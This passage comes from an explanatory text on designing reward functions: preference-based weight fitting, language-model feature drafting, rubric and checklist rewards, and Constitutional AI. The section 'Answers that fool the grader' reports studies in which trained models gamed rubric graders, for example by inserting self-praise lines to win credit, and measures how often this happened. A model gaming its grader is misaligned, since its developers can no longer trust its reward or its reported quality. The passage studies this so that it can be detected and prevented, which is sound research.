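The study also compared the human raters with a vision-language model acting as judge. The model's completion ratings were about as close to the benchmark as the humans' for poor agents, but for high-scoring agents they were off by about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.23 for the humans. A method that relies on such a judge may therefore be less reliable at picking the best reward as its agents improve.

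Some of the judge's errors came from the clips it was given. In several, the camera angle hid the outcome, but the judge rated them anyway. The researchers noticed this only when they watched the clips themselves, and they then rendered those clips again from a better angle. The judge also received only 20 frames from each run, or one in every 50 steps of an Assistax task, and more frames would not show how hard the robot was pressing. The researchers recommend giving the judge measurements of whatever matters to the task, such as speed. A designer who has a force reading could also put a limit on force in the reward itself.

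## Choosing readable features and fitting their weights by comparison

A designer who adds a force reading to the scratching robot's reward still has to decide how many points to subtract for each newton, and many of the Hungry-Thirsty experts failed at this step. The designer can leave it to an algorithm. A person or a language model chooses readable features, such as trip time or the number of hard brakes, and the algorithm fits their weights to a user's comparisons of behaviours.

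The user reads a question such as "Would you rather arrive ten minutes sooner or have one fewer hard brake?" instead of watching two videos. This takes seconds, even if the trips last an hour. Each answer still gives at most one bit of information, but the algorithm only has to learn a few weights, not a reward for every state the agent might reach.

### Each answer cuts the space of weights

Suppose the reward for a car trip has two terms, with weights of zero or more:

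R = w₁ × (minutes saved ÷ 10) + w₂ × (hard brakes avoided)

Doubling both weights doesn't change the order of the trips, so only the ratio of the weights matters. If we plot the weights as a point (w₁, w₂), the line from the origin to that point has an angle θ, where tan θ = w₂/w₁. At 0° the passenger cares only about time, and at 90° only about braking.

If a passenger would rather save ten minutes than avoid one hard brake, then w₁ > w₂ and θ is below 45°, which rules out half of the possible angles. The best next question halves the remaining range at 22.5°, where one hard brake is as bad as a 4.1-minute delay. The table shows this process for a passenger who dislikes a hard brake as much as a 5.5-minute delay.

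| Minutes saved, against one hard brake fewer | Passenger prefers | Angles left |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | Faster trip | 0° to 45° |
| 4.1 | Fewer brakes | 22.5° to 45° |
| 6.7 | Faster trip | 22.5° to 33.8° |
| 5.3 | Fewer brakes | 28.1° to 33.8° |
| 6.0 | Faster trip | 28.1° to 30.9° |
| 5.7 | Faster trip | 28.1° to 29.5° |

Six answers narrow the range to 90°/2⁶, or about 1.4°. The program can now calculate that a hard brake is worth between 5.3 and 5.7 minutes to this passenger.

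With three features, the weights are a point in three-dimensional space, and each answer cuts that space with a plane through the origin. In general, if the user prefers trip A to trip B, the weights must satisfy

w · (x_A − x_B) ≥ 0

where w lists the weights and x_A and x_B list the feature totals of the two trips. The weights that agree with every answer so far form a cone with flat sides, and each new answer slices off part of it.

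*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to driving. The program chooses the question that should remove the most volume from the space of possible weights. It constructs both trajectories for each question, using only ones that the car could drive. In simulation, it found the right reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct their own trajectories. The researchers also tried it with real people.

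### Questions that are too close to call

The last question in the table offers the passenger 5.7 minutes in exchange for something worth 5.5 minutes to them, and hardly anyone could answer that reliably. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that must learn how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. If it tries to halve the range, it asks the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which look the same.

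They also found a flaw in the volume measure. The highest score it can give a question with two options is one half, and a question that shows the same clip twice gets that score. This happens because the measure favours questions whose answers are hard to predict, and nobody can predict which of two identical clips a user will pick. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that the measure works in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question usually gets stuck on a more useful one.

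One way to choose questions is by the expected information from the answer, which is zero if both clips are the same. In simulations, this method led to faster learning, and people who tried it with a Fetch robot reported that its questions were easier to answer.

They also derive a rule to stop asking questions when the expected value of another answer is less than the effort of giving it. For the passenger in the table, a seventh answer would reduce the uncertainty about a hard brake from 19 seconds to about 10, which few passengers would consider worth another question.

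### Which features to include

These methods start from an existing list of features. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) also covers how to draw up the list. Its process is to find the objectives and ways to measure them, select the terms, and then fit the weights.

The designer begins by listing what the agent should do and asking why each item matters. Someone who wants a car to avoid traffic and roadworks probably wants to save time, and someone who wants it to avoid tolls and burn less fuel wants to save money. The designer keeps asking until the answer is something that matters for its own sake. This should identify many of the proxies in the published driving rewards, such as a bonus for staying in one lane.

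The designer then picks something measurable for each objective, such as trip duration in seconds for time or passenger ratings for comfort. If nothing measurable fits an objective, Shi and Knox recommend breaking it into more concrete parts. If an agent could game one measurement, they recommend using several that would be hard to game all at once.

The resulting list is usually too long, and some items on it cause others. Suppose the designer cares about passenger discomfort and brake wear. Hard braking causes both, and sharp turns also cause discomfort. Measuring discomfort requires a survey that takes 5 units of effort, and inspecting the brakes takes 3. Counting instances of either hard braking or sharp turns takes 1 unit each. If nothing else causes discomfort or wear, the designer can count both for 2 units and skip the survey and inspection, which would take 8.

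A set of terms is sufficient if every causal chain leading to something the designer cares about passes through at least one of them. Finding the lowest-cost sufficient set is equivalent to finding the lowest-cost way to cut off all flow through a network of pipes, which standard algorithms can do quickly even for large networks. The algorithm needs a correct map of the causes, which the designer or another expert has to draw. Shi and Knox suggest that designers who are unsure about parts of the map or the costs start with everything they care about and replace high-cost items with lower-cost causes until the list fits the budget.

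This step can reintroduce a problem the first step was meant to solve. Hard braking causes discomfort, but a driver may need to brake hard to avoid hitting a child. A reward that penalizes hard braking specifies how the car should drive as well as what it should achieve. Shi and Knox criticize extra reward terms for this reason, yet in their own list of examples they measure collisions by peak acceleration, which an emergency stop also raises. A designer who replaces an outcome with its causes should check whether the agent might sometimes have a good reason to produce those causes.

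### How many questions it takes

To fit the weights, Shi and Knox use an established family of optimization methods. The program starts with a box that contains all the weights it considers possible. It finds a central point of the region that remains and asks a question whose cut passes near that point, so that either answer removes a large part of the region. The number of questions is

O(n log κ), where κ = nR/ε

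Here n is the number of reward terms, R is the radius of the starting box, and ε is the error the designer will tolerate in the weights. The O means the number of questions grows no faster than n log κ, ignoring a constant factor.

With R = 1, ε = 0.01 and logarithms to base 2, n log κ is about 45 for five terms and 100 for ten. Because of the missing constant, these figures show how the number of questions grows, not the number itself. Doubling the number of terms slightly more than doubles the questions needed. Making ε ten times smaller raises the figure for five terms only from 45 to about 61, so greater precision requires relatively few extra questions if the answers are reliable.

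The program makes up both options in every question, so it can scale or round the numbers to make them easier to think about. Comparing 57 minutes with ten hard brakes divides the possible weights in the same way as comparing 5.7 minutes with one.

The bound assumes that the user never makes a mistake. Because the program asks only about weights that are still possible, the answers can never contradict each other. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means that the program can't detect a mistake. Suppose the passenger in the earlier table presses the wrong button on the first question and answers correctly from then on. The program now searches between 45° and 90°, and the next five answers each keep the lower half of the remaining range. The final range, 45° to 46.4°, is consistent with all six answers, but it values avoiding a hard brake at 10 to 10.5 minutes, almost twice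 the true value.

Bıyık and colleagues instead give every set of weights a probability and adjust it after each answer:

P(weights | answer) ∝ P(answer | weights) × P(weights)

If the program allows for mistakes, a wrong answer makes the true weights less likely but doesn't rule them out, and later answers can make them more likely again. A designer whose program rules out conflicting weights after each answer could at least repeat the first question at the end.

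The bound also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features. No weight for temperature can represent a passenger who likes the car at 22 °C and dislikes both 16 °C and 28 °C, because a weighted sum can only make warmer always better or always worse. The designer can fix this by using the distance from 22 °C as the feature, but has to know about the preference first. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can fit curves of many shapes. The designer then loses the short list of weights that people could read.

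Finally, the list of features has to include everything that matters to the user. If the questions mention only minutes and hard brakes, a passenger who gets carsick on winding roads can't say so. They might also choose the faster trip because they assume it takes the straighter motorway, and the program would then overestimate how much they care about time.

Shi and Knox's framework is a theoretical proposal without experiments. We don't yet know whether people can draw the causal maps it needs, or how many of their answers would be wrong.

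### Two language models draw up the features

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) describe and test a more automated version called EARS. They designed it for tasks where trying out bad behaviour is expensive or dangerous, so the agent doesn't have to act before the reward is finished.

EARS starts with a conversation between two copies of Gemini 3 Pro, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They receive a short description of the task and Python code that describes what the agent can observe. Following a fixed series of prompts, they list objectives that people might have, drop those that can't be computed from the observations, and write a Python function for each of the rest. For a pandemic, the resulting features might be the share of people in critical condition, the strictness of the current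 rules and hospital capacity. The models also guess the range of each feature's total over a trajectory.

The next stage fits the weights. A program creates "imagined trajectories" by drawing a random total for each feature from its range. It generates many pairs and picks the one where the choice of better trajectory varies most across the weights that are still plausible. The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features, because the researchers expected such pairs to be easier to judge. For example, a user might judge whether strict rules with few critical cases are better than milder rules with more. Comparing a couple of totals is also far easier than watching two long trajectories.

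Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on simulations of pandemic rules, insulin dosing and highway driving. EARS had to recover two hidden rewards in each simulation, one at a time. In the main practical test, Gemini read a description of what the stakeholder wanted and judged each pair three times, and the program took the majority answer. For comparison, Gemini also wrote a reward directly from the same description, in one attempt, without the rounds of training and revision that Eureka and similar methods use.

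The table shows the TAC between each resulting reward and the hidden one on 500 simulator trajectories, averaged over three runs. Here, both methods received a very detailed description that another language model had written after reading the hidden reward's code.

| Task and hidden reward | Direct prompting | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: health, strictness, stability and political cost | Close to 0 | 0.32 |
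| Pandemic: the same without political cost | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin: health risk | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: cost of treatment | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Highway: speed, safe gaps and comfort | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Highway: average speed | 1.00 | 0.97 |

EARS did much better on insulin with the health reward, but neither method came close on the highway reward that combines speed, gaps and comfort. The results are also very uncertain with only three runs, and the 0.20 has a standard error of 0.20.

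The researchers also tried more realistic descriptions that gave the goals, the outcomes to avoid and the trade-offs in ordinary language. With these, EARS scored 0.85 on the insulin health reward, compared with 0.27 for direct prompting. On the combined highway reward, EARS scored close to zero, compared with 0.27 for direct prompting.

### When a detailed description doesn't help

Direct prompting often did no better with a detailed description than with none. For the insulin health reward, Gemini scored 0.16 when given only the task and 0.21 when given the full description, a difference well within the margin of error. For the pandemic reward with political cost, it scored close to zero either way, even though the full description included numerical trade-offs, for example that one more percentage point of the population in critical condition is as bad as the strictest lockdown.

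The description did help with simpler rewards. It raised the score for average highway speed from 0.67 to 1.00 and had an even larger effect on the insulin cost reward. Language models may therefore handle turning a description into a reward when there is little to balance, but have more trouble when several terms interact. This would explain why it helps to ask the model about one trade-off at a time, as EARS does, although this requires many more calls to the language model.

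### Imagined and real trajectories

In other tests, a program answered the questions according to the hidden reward. With 2,000 answers that included some random errors, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the two pandemic rewards, 0.74 and 0.71 on the two insulin rewards, and 0.90 on average highway speed. It needed far fewer answers than a neural network that learned from real trajectories step by step, and it generally matched or beat another network that learned from each real trajectory's totals.

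These scores probably overstate how well EARS performs. The hidden reward can only score real steps in the simulator, so the researchers had to build a version that could score imagined totals. They fitted that version to the hidden reward's ranking of the same 500 trajectories they later used to calculate TAC. Its answers therefore contained information about the test. The results with Gemini's answers don't have this problem.

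The choice of features seems to matter more than whether the trajectories are real. When the researchers skipped the conversation and drew imagined trajectories from the agent's raw observations, the score fell from 0.94 to near zero for the pandemic reward without political cost, and from 0.74 to 0.44 for the insulin health reward. Most raw observations are unrelated to the objectives, and the program asked many questions about them.

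No person answered the questions in these experiments. At ten seconds per question, 2,000 answers would take someone more than five hours. Some questions might also make little sense, because the program draws each total separately. It could describe a pandemic with no restrictions, a full year of normal life and hardly any critical cases, which everyone would prefer but no policy could achieve. A doctor or an official might refuse to take such a question seriously, or assume that something else had gone wrong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether people can judge impossible trajectories. Sadigh's team avoided the problem by constructing only trajectories that the car could drive, but this requires a model of how the car moves.

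The tests also did not include training an agent on each reward, which would have taken too much computation. A high TAC is therefore the only evidence that the rewards are good, and an agent may still find behaviour that none of the 500 trajectories contained.

### Repairing a reward that is already written

EARS can only weigh the features on its list. PBRR, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' 2025 method for repairing hand-written rewards, can correct for features that nobody has named, because its correction g is a neural network that takes the agent's full state before and after each action as input.

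Each written reward in their tests had a flaw of this kind. The pandemic reward left out the political cost of lockdowns, so the agent kept strict rules in place when few people were infected. The traffic reward counted average speed, so the agent's cars blocked a slip road to stop other vehicles from joining the motorway and slowing it down. The insulin reward favoured saving money over the patient's health. In the tomato-watering game, the agent could go to a sprinkler that made the tomatoes look watered when they weren't.

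After two rounds of corrections, PBRR's agents outperformed those of every alternative in three of the four tasks. In traffic, they matched agents that learned a reward from scratch. The alternatives also tended to get worse again as they collected more answers. This would be a serious problem in practice because a designer without the true reward can't tell which round produced the best agent.

PBRR's agents outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks, and PBRR still did at least as well as the alternatives when that policy was random. PBRR uses a special loss that mostly lowers rewards that are too high. With the ordinary loss, the repaired reward started to give credit for the reference policy's mistakes, and the results were worse and less stable in every task.

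But when the researchers trained agents for longer on the repaired insulin reward, performance eventually got worse, presumably because the agents found errors that the comparisons had missed. The repaired rewards for traffic and the pandemic continued to work.

The number of labels is a bigger obstacle. The methods that competed with PBRR received 361 to 6,241 comparisons per round. The researchers simulated the answers because experts would have been too expensive. Even at one minute per pair of full trajectories, a person would need 6 to 104 hours for one round.

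A repaired reward is also only partly readable. The designer can still read the original terms and can switch g off, but can't see what g penalizes. To recover some readability, the designer could look at the moments when g lowers the reward most and try to name what they have in common. If they all show rules getting stricter while infections are low, the designer could add that as a feature and ask about its weight directly.

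### What the agent's observations must contain

Even the largest set of observations in the EARS tests, the 312 numbers in the pandemic test, came with code that explained what the numbers meant, so the language models could write a function for the share of people in critical condition. They could not have done this for the 9,408 pixel values in the ladder task. Shi and Knox's framework also needs something measurable for every objective. PBRR's correction could take pixels as input, but someone first has to write the reward it corrects.

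For the ladder task, PRESCA's classifier could supply the missing measurement by counting the steps the agent spends in the storage area. The observer could then set the penalty by answering questions such as "Would you rather the agent took ten more steps, or spent one more step in the storage area?" Someone who wants the agent to keep out will always choose the detour. If each question again halves the remaining angles, the detours are about 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 41 steps long. Six answers would then show that a step in the storage area is at least as bad as 41 ordinary steps, which is probably enough to keep the agent out on a seven-by-seven grid.

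However, the observer's answers concern real steps in the storage area, while the reward counts only the steps that the classifier detects. If the classifier misses half of them, the effective penalty drops on average from 41 steps to about 20. If it always misses the same corner, the agent can stand there without penalty.

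## Written criteria and pairwise preferences in training language models

A language model's internal features are as opaque to its users as the pixels were to the observer of the ladder task, but users can read the text it produces. They can describe a good answer in ordinary words, and a second language model, the grader, can check answers against that description. The grader serves the same purpose as PRESCA's storage-area classifier but needs no labelled images.

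People can also compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model can learn from their choices as it did with clips. Developers of chat assistants have used this method widely. Mathematics and programming often need neither comparisons nor written criteria, because a program can check the final answer or run the code. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work that uses written criteria even in these areas, to penalize faulty reasoning behind a correct answer. Medical advice, essays and everyday requests have no automatic check, so the developer has to rely on criteria, comparisons or both.

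### From criteria to a reward

A rubric is a list of criteria for answering a prompt, each with a weight. The grader gives criterion k a score sₖ of 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Suppose a student asks how to test for carbon dioxide, an example from Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*. Answer A recommends bubbling the gas through limewater, which turns milky. Answer B adds that the milky substance dissolves slightly in acid. Answer C only suggests holding a burning splint in the gas. A rubric with three criteria might score them like this:

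| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that limewater turns milky | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains how to bring the gas into contact with the limewater | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves out facts the student doesn't need | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

The original example has only the first criterion, so A and B both get full marks. With all three criteria, B loses 3 of the 16 points, and anyone can see why. A reward model trained on comparisons might also rank B below A, but nobody could trace the difference to a particular fault.

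During training, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and the algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The average here is 0.67, so training makes both A and B more likely. How the weight on unnecessary facts affects training depends on the other answers the model produces.

The weights are therefore as hard to choose as they were for hand-written rewards. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, then gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They got the best results overall by showing the grader the labelled criteria and asking it for a single rating from 1 to 10, instead of computing a weighted sum. This avoids choosing weights, but nobody can see how the grader balanced the criteria.

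Comparisons can also supply the weights for written criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes a test with 80 evaluators in which a program used up to eight choices from each. Each choice between two answers ruled out some weights, as in the fitting of readable features. If no weights fit someone's choices, no weighted sum of those criteria can represent that person's preference. If some weights fit, the developer still has to check them against further choices.

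### Rubrics against ratings

Gunjal and colleagues tested their method on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They trained the same small model with different rewards and measured its score on 1,000 held-out prompts. In some versions, a language model could consult a reference answer, either while rating the trained model's answers or while writing the rubrics:

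| Reward during training | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| One overall rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a language model | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Rubrics helped in both cases, but rating with a reference answer worked about as well as using a rubric without one. The developer might therefore gain as much from finding good reference answers as from writing criteria. Rubrics written by people led to a score of 34.8%, so a language model with reference answers could write the rubrics instead.

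The test used rubrics, which may favour models trained on them. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini graded answers in both training and the final test, so a model that learned to exploit its grading mistakes would also have scored higher on the test. Exploiting those mistakes can't explain a gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with known answers. But none of these experiments included a reward model trained on comparisons.

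### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They had a model write two answers to each of many real user instructions. For each method, they used it to choose the better answer in each pair, kept the 40% of pairs with the clearest differences, and trained a copy of the model on those choices.

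The checklist method used a larger language model to write yes-or-no questions for every instruction, such as "Is the generated text in Spanish?", and rate each question's importance from 0 to 100. A grader then scored both answers on each question. Where possible, a short program also checked the answer, because language models are bad at tasks such as counting letters. The alternatives included two published reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and having the same grader give one overall score without a checklist.

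| Test | Before training | Checklist | Same grader, no checklist | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval: all instructions followed, strict scoring | 72.5 | 72.6 | 68.9 | 68.0 | 70.2 |
| InFoBench: requirements met | 78.1 | 84.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 |
| FollowBench: all constraints met | 71.4 | 75.3 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 |
| Arena-Hard: wins, adjusted for style | 42.8 | 48.4 | 44.4 | 50.3 | 46.4 |
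| AlpacaEval: wins, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 37.1 | 33.4 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

Checklists did best on the first three tests, which check specific requirements. Skywork did best on the last two, which compare overall quality with another model's answers. This is roughly what we would expect if checklists are better for preferences people can name and comparisons also capture preferences they can't name. However, language models judged the overall quality, and human readers might not agree with them. Small differences may also be noise, as the researchers acknowledge for IFEval.

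The middle column isolates the effect of the checklist, since the grader is the same. In one example, a user wanted a short greeting translated into Spanish. Without a checklist, the grader gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a garbled mixture of languages. With a checklist that required it to judge whether the translation was accurate and complete, the grader gave the garbled answer 0.

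Skywork and ArmoRM were better than checklists at predicting which of two answers people preferred. On safety questions, for example, they were right 93.0% and 90.5% of the time, compared with 71.4% for checklists. But models trained on their choices followed instructions less reliably than models trained with checklists. A reward that predicts people's choices well may therefore be a poor one to train on.

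Checklists have their own drawbacks. Grading the answers to 130,000 instructions took about four days on eight high-end graphics processors. In early experiments, some models also learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, so Viswanathan and colleagues added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly and leave out irrelevant material.

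### Answers that fool the grader

A trained model can get credit for criteria it hasn't met. Rezaei and colleagues mention models that learned to praise their own answers by writing lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often led the grader to judge the advice relevant.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this kind of thing happens. They trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three of the strongest language models available to them formed a panel that checked the grades but had no influence on training. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at criteria that the grader had just started to credit and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected:

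exploitation rate = weight of new credits the panel rejects / weight of all new credits

With the weak grader, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Before training, the weak grader had wrongly credited a medical criterion in only about 10% of its judgements. A developer who tested it on ordinary answers would have greatly underestimated the problem, because training steers the model towards answers that the grader misjudges.

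The grader made three kinds of mistake about equally often. It accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferred a claim the answer never made, or gave credit just for being on the right topic. For example, if a criterion required both the usual dose of a drug and the daily maximum, an answer with only the usual dose might pass. Developers can split such criteria in two, but the other mistakes require a more careful grader.

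In medicine, the model trained with the weak grader reached its best HealthBench score at step 200, then lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Its training reward did not show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no outside grader. They give the model the rubric, collect its answers, and measure how likely the model is to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

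Other researchers try to prevent exploitation or detect it sooner. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the model does not train on one fixed rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately give a grader known biases so they can see when a model starts to exploit them and test ways of detecting the exploitation.

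### What rubrics leave out

Even a perfect grader would still apply an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong grader with answers from the same model before training. The panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the earlier model on 78.4% when they were not.

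The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without a rubric. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false.

The rubrics help explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for including something made up 90.2% of their weight. Those that check whether claims are true or penalize unwanted content made up only 8.6%. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the model met by 14.9 percentage points and lowered the share of the others by 2.0. Ignoring the few criteria that fit neither group, the total reward changed by about

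0.902 × 14.9 − 0.086 × 2.0 = 13.3 points

so the loss hardly registers. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that their evidence is a correlation, and they trained each version only once. But the explanation is plausible, because it is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than every way it could mislead or bore the reader.

The rubric-free test also used pairwise comparisons, though language models made them. A developer who trains on a rubric could ask people to compare a few dozen answers from before and after training. If people prefer the old answers even though the rubric score rose, the rubric is probably missing something.

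### Finding criteria in people's choices

Someone who has already collected comparisons may be able to work out the criteria behind them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, use a language model to look for a short list of principles that would reproduce people's choices:

1. The language model reads each pair and the person's choice, then suggests principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
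2. A program groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the program counts how often the result matches the person's choice.
5. The program keeps the principles with the most correct choices after subtracting the wrong ones, and drops any that seldom apply.

The researchers test the list by asking a language model to use it to judge pairs that weren't used to write it. Language models already share many of people's preferences, so high agreement with people's choices would be weak evidence that the list works. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed all the choices in one dataset. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a list, and with 66% when it used principles extracted from 65 other reversed choices. In a larger test with 324 choices for extraction, the figures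 were 34% and 61%.

The principles thus help predict the choices, but they still get more than a third of them wrong. On the original choices, GPT-4o did about as well without the list. Without the fourth and fifth steps, the lists did no better than guessing in the tests with reversed preferences, so a developer shouldn't trust a language model's explanation of a choice just because it sounds plausible.

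A principle can predict a person's choices without being the reason for them. If polite answers are usually longer, "select the more polite output" and "select the longer output" may fit the choices equally well. To find out which people care about, a developer would have to show them pairs in which the shorter answer is more polite.

### Length, lists and refusals

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, extract criteria without asking a language model to explain individual choices. They convert each answer in a pair into a list of numbers and subtract one list from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input with only a few of its available features, to represent these differences. It has 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair.

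A language model names each feature after looking at five pairs in which it is strong, and another checks whether the name fits new pairs. A statistical model then estimates how much each feature affects people's choices when the answers are equally long. Across seven datasets, these features achieved on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. In one dataset, people had written down why they chose an answer, and 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for inactive features.

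The table shows, in percentage points, how some features change an answer's chance of winning. LMArena is a site where people vote on chatbot answers, HH-RLHF is a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and Community Alignment collects conversations about people's values.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
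| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

A reward model trained on these choices could learn to favour heavy formatting, confident answers and harmful compliance. The refusals on LMArena were often correct responses to toxic requests, but voters preferred the answer that complied. When Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 such choices, the reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%). Its accuracy on other subjects hardly changed.

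The result for sustainability shows how easily a reward model could learn the wrong preference. Most of the people who made those choices described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so they probably didn't object to sustainability in general. The prompts hadn't called for it. But a reward model trained on those choices might lower the score of an answer about sustainable travel even when the user has asked for one.

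Length is another unwanted cue. Findeis and colleagues found that choosing the "overly lengthy" answer matched about 57% of the relevant choices in data from LMArena (then called Chatbot Arena) and 58% in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics. The effect is small, but it applied to nearly every pair, and training on even a small preference for length can make every answer longer. Movva and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that training on human preferences can make models flatter users or sound too confident.

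Some style preferences are not mistakes, though. Most people in the Community Alignment dataset preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. A language model trained with a single reward model would tend to give everyone lists. With readable features, the developer can adjust this preference for each user without adjusting political preferences.

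### New criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues use comparisons to extend a rubric during training. For each prompt, a language model compares eight answers from the current version of the model being trained with eight from an earlier version. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. For example, if the model being trained has started adding irrelevant chemistry to its answers, the comparison can lead to a criterion that penalises this before it becomes more common.

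The error in the direction of training has a proven upper limit proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a criterion that matters therefore lowers the limit. The proof assumes that the user's real preference is a weighted sum of criteria, which may not be true of something like tone.

The new criteria raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 46.4% to 55.0%, but after adjusting for length, it rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%. Much of the gain may therefore come from longer answers. The method also did better on that test than adding the same general requirements to every rubric or extracting criteria from one answer at a time.

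In this method, a language model identifies the differences and selects the ones that matter, and no person chooses between the answers. The new criteria therefore reflect the model's assessment of quality. A developer who wants them to reflect users' preferences would have to ask users to compare some of the same pairs.

### Preferences that don't fit in a rubric

People can dispute written criteria before training starts. A doctor who sees "includes a disclaimer" in a medical rubric can object that it will lead to pointless warnings, and the developer can delete that line. With a reward model trained on comparisons, the doctor would have to notice the warnings in the trained model's answers, and someone would then have to find the comparisons that caused them.

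But a user might want a letter of condolence that is warm without being sentimental. A criterion such as "the letter has the right tone" would leave the grader to interpret "right", as with the "natural" walk. The user could instead show what they mean by comparing letters.

It is unclear how much of this tacit quality reward models capture. They predict people's choices better than Movva and colleagues' readable features do, but the difference could come from tone and rhythm or from other unwanted cues that nobody has named. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a reward model may be better when accuracy matters most. That makes sense for predicting choices, but a developer who trains a model on the predictions also has to care about why people made those choices.

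### Written principles that produce comparisons

Developers can also use written principles to generate the comparisons. TDWI (2026), a training provider for data professionals, describes one such method, Anthropic's Constitutional AI. The model being trained writes two answers to the same prompt, and a separate model judges which one better follows a list of written principles, the constitution. A reward model then learns from these judgements, so people can read the principles but not the resulting reward.

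According to *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic now uses its constitution at various stages of training. Claude models use the document to produce training data, including example conversations, answers that fit the stated values, and rankings of possible answers. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the new document relies more on general principles than on rigid rules, though it keeps some absolute limits, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons.

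General principles cover more situations than a rubric for a single prompt, but they leave more to the judgment of the model that ranks the answers. Anthropic has published the full text of *Claude's Constitution* (2026), so anyone can object to a particular principle. But if a user dislikes one of Claude's answers, the cause could be the wording of a principle, the way a model applied it when ranking answers, or something else in training. Reading the document lets the user check only the wording.

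## Checking what the agent was told

Reading a constitution or a reward function doesn't show how a trained agent will behave, but a designer can find out more with four checks. The first needs no trained agent, and the last takes the most human time.

### Comparisons kept out of the fitting

Before fitting a reward, the designer sets aside some of the user's comparisons. Afterwards, a program counts how often the fitted reward orders those pairs as the user did. A hand-written reward isn't fitted, so the designer can check it against all the comparisons and summarize the result as a TAC score.

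The training and test sets should have no trajectories in common. Otherwise, the reward model may order a test pair correctly only because it learned in training that one of the two clips usually wins. The designer also has to allow for the user's mistakes, because if 10% of the answers are wrong, even a perfect reward will match only about 90% of them. Small tests also leave a lot of doubt. Even if the model orders all 50 pairs in a test correctly, its true error rate could be almost 6%.

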